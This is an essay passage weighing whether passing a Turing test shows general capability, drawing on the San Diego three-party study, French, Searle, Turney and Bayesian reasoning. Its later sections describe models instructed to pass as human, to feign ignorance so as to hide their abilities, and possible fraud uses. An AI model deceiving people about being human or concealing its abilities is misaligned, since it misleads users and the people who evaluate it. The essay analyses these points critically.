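A captioning system can imitate people well without describing images accurately. Live conversation seems a better guide to ability because the judge can change the subject, so passing a conversational test might be evidence of general capability. Four academics at UC San Diego offered a usable definition of general capability in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, which Johnson summarises in an article for the University of California. They require breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in each area. They don't require perfection because no person is perfect.

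The argument from a pass to general capability has four steps:

1. The judge may ask about anything.
2. A machine needs general ability to keep giving human-like answers to such questions.
3. The machine kept giving human-like answers.
4. The machine therefore has general ability.

Much depends on the word "may". A machine that would fail every question about chemistry can still pass if no judge asks one.

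### What judges ask

In a domain-limited test, the organisers rule out most subjects in advance. PARRY's interviewers asked psychiatric questions, and restaurant staff ask a caller about times and the number of guests. Passing such a test is evidence of ability only in the subjects it covers.

In open tests, judges choose what to ask, and they mostly make small talk. In the San Diego three-party study, only 12 per cent of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning, and that figure includes questions about current events. GPT-4.5 with its persona played 254 games and lost 69, a win rate of 73 per cent. If 12 per cent of its games, or about 30, included such a question, all 30 could have been among its 69 losses.

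There is no particular reason to think it did. Jones and Bergen have put the full transcripts online, so anyone could calculate GPT-4.5's win rate in those games alone. But with 30 games the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points, and some of the questions were probably easy. A better study would randomly assign some judges to spend the whole game on reasoning problems.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing's test excludes the trick questions that computer scientists use to expose chatbots, such as who was defenceless in the sentence "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln because he was defenseless". This exclusion would further narrow the range of questions, and it is hard to reconcile with Turing's remark on the radio that jurors could ask anything.

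In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) uses two of Daniel Dennett's terms to describe how judges behave. In "friendly conversation", an ordinary person chats with the machine without trying to expose it, and in "aggressive probing", an AI expert looks for what it lacks. The San Diego games fall between the two, because the judges knew one witness was a machine but mostly chatted anyway.

Rapaport's expert compares the machine with an ideally intelligent human, who has most or all of the features that experts associate with intelligence. That standard seems too high for a Turing test, because many human witnesses would fail it too. Rapaport also suggests asking whether a system consistently passes many tests with many judges, which is more useful.

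In 1994, the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that an unintelligent machine might pass the test by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that enough long conversations with different skilled judges can make this as unlikely as one wishes. For example, a machine with a 30 per cent chance of fooling each judge has about six chances in a million of fooling ten in a row. But repeating the test doesn't rule out a trick that works on nearly every judge, such as writing in slang.

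### What it takes to answer like a person

Keith Gunderson thought success in the imitation game showed only one skill. In 1964 he compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that conversation draws on many skills, including memory, simple arithmetic, and some knowledge of politics and the rules of games. It adds that a machine startlingly good at the game could not be useless at everything else.

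The reply is convincing if the judge moves between those subjects and presses for details, but much less so if the conversation is four messages about the witness's day.

James Moor made a weaker claim for the test than the one in the four-step argument. In *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), he defended it as a source of inductive evidence and rejected the common view that it is an operational definition. Block had objected that treating the test as a definition makes it infallible by decree, so nobody could sensibly ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent.

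On Moor's reading, people can question the conclusion they drew from a pass and change their minds. They would withdraw it, for example, if they discovered that a hidden person had been operating the machine by remote control. Moor also required the machine to have passed "a rigorous Turing test", as quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why rigour matters:

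*odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a capable machine passes ÷ chance that an incapable machine passes)*

Suppose a capable machine fools the judge in 60 per cent of short, friendly chats and an incapable one in 25 per cent. One pass then multiplies the odds that a machine of unknown capability is capable by 2.4. If long, probing interviews reduce those rates to 50 per cent and 1 per cent, one pass multiplies the odds by 50, even though the capable machine now passes less often.

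In San Diego, GPT-4.5 with a persona won about three times as often as ELIZA over 254 games, which is strong evidence that it is a better conversationalist. A conclusion about general capability would require comparing it with a machine that chats well but can do little else, and the San Diego trials had no such machine. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot may be the nearest example, but its judges could only read its conversations, not question it.

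The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that a probing enough test would demand far more than general ability. *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (French, 2000) describes such a test. The judge first puts a list of odd questions to a sample of the population. People rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a computer company, or of air-filled bags for crossing swamps on foot. They also say whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles in the foot or cold water on the head. The judge then asks the witnesses the same questions and compares their answers with the population's.

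French called these questions "subcognitive" because people answer them from unconscious associations formed by living in a human body and culture. French thought only something with that experience could answer as people do. If so, a pass would be very strong evidence of intelligence, but even a brilliant machine would always fail if it hadn't lived a human life. French therefore considered the test virtually useless for detecting intelligence in general.

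Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied to French with an experiment. His program had no body and no experiences, but it answered a sample of French's questions appropriately by querying a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. The associations French had in mind leave statistical traces in what people write, and a program can find those traces.

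Turney's result removes an obstacle to machines passing the test, but it also weakens the argument that passing shows general ability. If statistics from web pages are enough to answer questions meant to reveal a lifetime of experience, giving human-like answers may require less ability than it seems to. French may still be right about some questions, such as those about bodily experience that let rock climbers recognize a language model.

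John Searle's 1980 objection concerns understanding more than capability. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following written rules to answer messages in Chinese. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything.

Even so, a correct explanation of a contract is just as useful to a client if nobody in the room understood it. Searle's argument would count against capability only if a lack of understanding made the answers worse, and he assumes that it doesn't.

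In a 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, the Cambridge professor Sarah Dillon called the Turing test irrelevant because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". Like Searle's objection, this describes how a model produces text but doesn't establish how hard a problem the model can solve.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) attributes such dismissals partly to the "AI effect", the habit of saying that a task needs intelligence until a machine does it. Gonçalves asks who, before language models, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. Still, people are sometimes right to change their minds. They had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability after programs that could do nothing else beat world champions.

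### Whether the answers were human-like

A verdict of "human" shows that the answers seemed human to one judge. In the San Diego games with a persona, software could still pick out the machine at least 87 per cent of the time, so the messages differed from human ones in some way that most judges missed. The judges also saw only about four messages from each witness, which is little evidence that a machine can sustain the imitation.

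On Gonçalves's reading of Turing, a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing discussed teaching a machine through experience. Turing warned that someone could arrange the experiences so that the machine automatically grew into a form planned in advance, and called this "a gross form of cheating".

Passing the test is better evidence of wider ability when a system learned to converse for other purposes than when it was built to pass. A pass by a program written for the test, such as Eugene Goostman, mainly shows that its developers found a weakness in the test or its judges. Turing probably did not mean to exclude such programs, since he wrote that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

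GPT-4.5 only partly meets Gonçalves's condition. OpenAI built it for general use, and it could already hold a conversation before the trial, but its writing style in the games came from a prompt that Jones and Bergen had developed for Turing tests.

### Low scores and hidden knowledge

A low pass rate is poor evidence of low capability. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but without a persona it won 21 per cent of its games, while ELIZA won 23 per cent. By Bayes' formula, a win multiplies the odds that the player was GPT-4o rather than ELIZA by about 0.9, so it is almost no evidence of which of the two was playing.

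French writes that failing "proves nothing", since many people would also fail if they had to take the computer's place.

High capability can even make a witness less likely to pass. If a witness wrote a flawless solution to a mathematical olympiad problem within seconds, the interrogator would probably identify it as a machine immediately.

François Chollet, an AI specialist then at Google, said in *Beyond Turing* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that language models succeed in Turing tests by memorising large amounts of text and cannot adapt. But the four academics who wrote in *Nature* credit current models with gold-medal performance at olympiads, and memorising alone is unlikely to win those medals, because each olympiad sets new problems. Chollet's objection to the test itself still holds, because he thinks intelligence lies in learning new skills efficiently, and a judge who makes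 small talk never asks the witness to learn one.

In San Diego, judges who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were among the most accurate. Feigning ignorance may therefore help a machine win. But a machine can reply "no idea lol" to a hard problem whether or not it can solve it, so a win achieved this way is no evidence that it can.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, also argues that the test discourages highly intelligent behaviour because the computer must avoid seeming "inhumanly smart".

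*Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that a machine must make mistakes like an average person to pass, while the developers of models such as ChatGPT aim for exceptional performance. Kabbach calls the result "artificial smartness" and concludes that such models are unlikely to pass. The results without a persona fit this prediction. But a short prompt describing a shy teenager made GPT-4.5 seem more ordinary than real people, so a model with exceptional abilities doesn't have to display them.

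Playing someone less knowledgeable takes a real but narrow skill, because the machine has to judge what that person would know. A machine playing a 19-year-old who dislikes maths, for example, needs a rough idea of what such people can't do, but it doesn't need any advanced maths.

The UC San Diego academics who wrote in *Nature* also give the Turing test a modest place. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who ran the trials) and David Danks argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They sort the evidence into three levels:

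| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

People who argue that current models have general capability say the best ones have reached expert level. Their case therefore rests mainly on what models can do when nobody asks them to hide their abilities. A Turing test adds little to that case if they are right, and even if they are wrong, a short conversation is unlikely to settle whether the models are generally capable.

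### When passes in separate fields add up

Passing a series of tests, each limited to one field, might be better evidence of general capability than passing in one open conversation, because the organisers can make sure someone asks about each field. Whether the passes together are evidence of general capability depends first on how the organisers choose the fields.

If they draw fields at random from a long list and the machine passes in all of them, they can estimate how much of the list it could handle. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the lowest plausible share is:

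*lowest plausible share = 0.05<sup>1 ÷ number of fields tested</sup>*

Passing in five out of five fields suggests that the machine would pass in at least 55 per cent of the fields on the list. Passing in ten out of ten raises the figure to 74 per cent. The calculation assumes that each trial is good enough for a pass to be meaningful, and it doesn't apply to fields outside the list.

The formula doesn't work if someone chooses the fields to suit the machine. A company that tests 20 fields and announces only the five passes has shown ability only in those five. The evidence also depends on which fields are tested. The six tasks in the study by Zhang and colleagues covered language and vision, but naming the main colour of a picture requires no expertise, and none of the tasks tested mathematics or science.

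One system also has to pass in every field. BLIP was the best imitator at writing captions and Detectron was the best at listing objects, but results from two specialised programs don't show that either has general capability. GPT-4o is better evidence because it attempted all six tasks and came close to chance on each, though the tasks were simple.

The instructions should also stay the same across tests. If the organisers give the machine a chemist's persona for the chemistry test and a nurse's persona for the nursing test, they do part of the task for it by telling it which role to play. A stricter design would use a single prompt, written before anyone knew which fields the tests would cover.

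Finally, the machine should be able to do the work, not just talk about it. In some fields the work is itself text, such as a proof or an essay, and an expert can check it. In others, a fluent conversation doesn't show whether the machine can do the work, as with the model that Segersven and Henttonen describe as fluent in climbing slang.

Some researchers have proposed broader tests for this reason. Stevan Harnad's "Total Turing Test" requires a robot with something like human senses and movement, and Gerald Erion's "Cartesian Test" adds practical problems from everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Erion's proposal because a machine would already need such problem-solving ability to pass the ordinary test. It assumes that judges would test for this ability, but the San Diego judges mostly did not.

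In 2003, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum took the opposite approach and proposed what is now called the Feigenbaum test, in which a computer tries to match an expert in a single field, such as chemistry. PARRY's role excused irrelevant answers, but a supposed chemist who can't explain a common reaction looks suspicious, so the machine has to show knowledge of the field.

A pass would therefore be much better evidence of ability in chemistry than a pass in an open test where nobody mentions chemistry, but it would not be evidence of ability in law or medicine. The judge would also need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer that sounds right. The couples-therapy experiment did not meet this condition, because members of the public judged ChatGPT's imitation of therapists.

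### Deceiving people and standing in for them

Melanie Mitchell, who studies complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, told Communications of the ACM in 2024 that people have taken the test "too literally". She thinks Turing meant the game as a way to help people picture an intelligent machine, not as a precise examination. She also said language models had not passed, but that was before the three-party study.

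Gonçalves also reads the game as a thought experiment, and reports that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, never considered running it. But Turing wrote about waiting until the end of the century and "then doing the experiment described", so he seems to have expected somebody to try.

CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on an article in *Science* that rejects evaluating AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human.

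Benjamin Bergen, who ran the San Diego trials with Jones, said in the UC San Diego press release that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". In 1950, a judge could hope to expose a machine with questions about chess or arithmetic. Computers are now better than people at both, so judges look for humour, personality and mistakes instead. Bergen and Jones acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human.

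A pass is more direct evidence of the ability to deceive than of general capability. To win, a machine has to make the judge believe that it is the human witness, and the win rate is how often it succeeds. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" and said they seem to be very good at it. The researchers instructed the models to pretend, so the result doesn't show that the models are inclined to deceive.

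A fraudster's target usually has no warning that a machine may be involved, so deceiving someone for five minutes could be easier outside the laboratory. But fraud also requires the target to do something, such as send money or reveal a password, perhaps after days of conversation and some checks on the other person's identity. To measure a machine's ability to commit fraud, researchers would have to record what people did as well as whom they judged to be human.

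Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. They suggest that models could already replace people in the parts of jobs done through brief conversations. Jones had earlier suggested using the test to check whether a service chatbot could make customers comfortable, an ability he called "flexible social intelligence".

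Passing as human is only part of replacing a worker, though. A receptionist also has to book the right table for the right night, which a win rate doesn't measure, so an employer would need to count correct bookings as well as callers who noticed a machine. A system can also do the task without passing as human. Google Duplex could still make a booking after it began announcing that it was automated.
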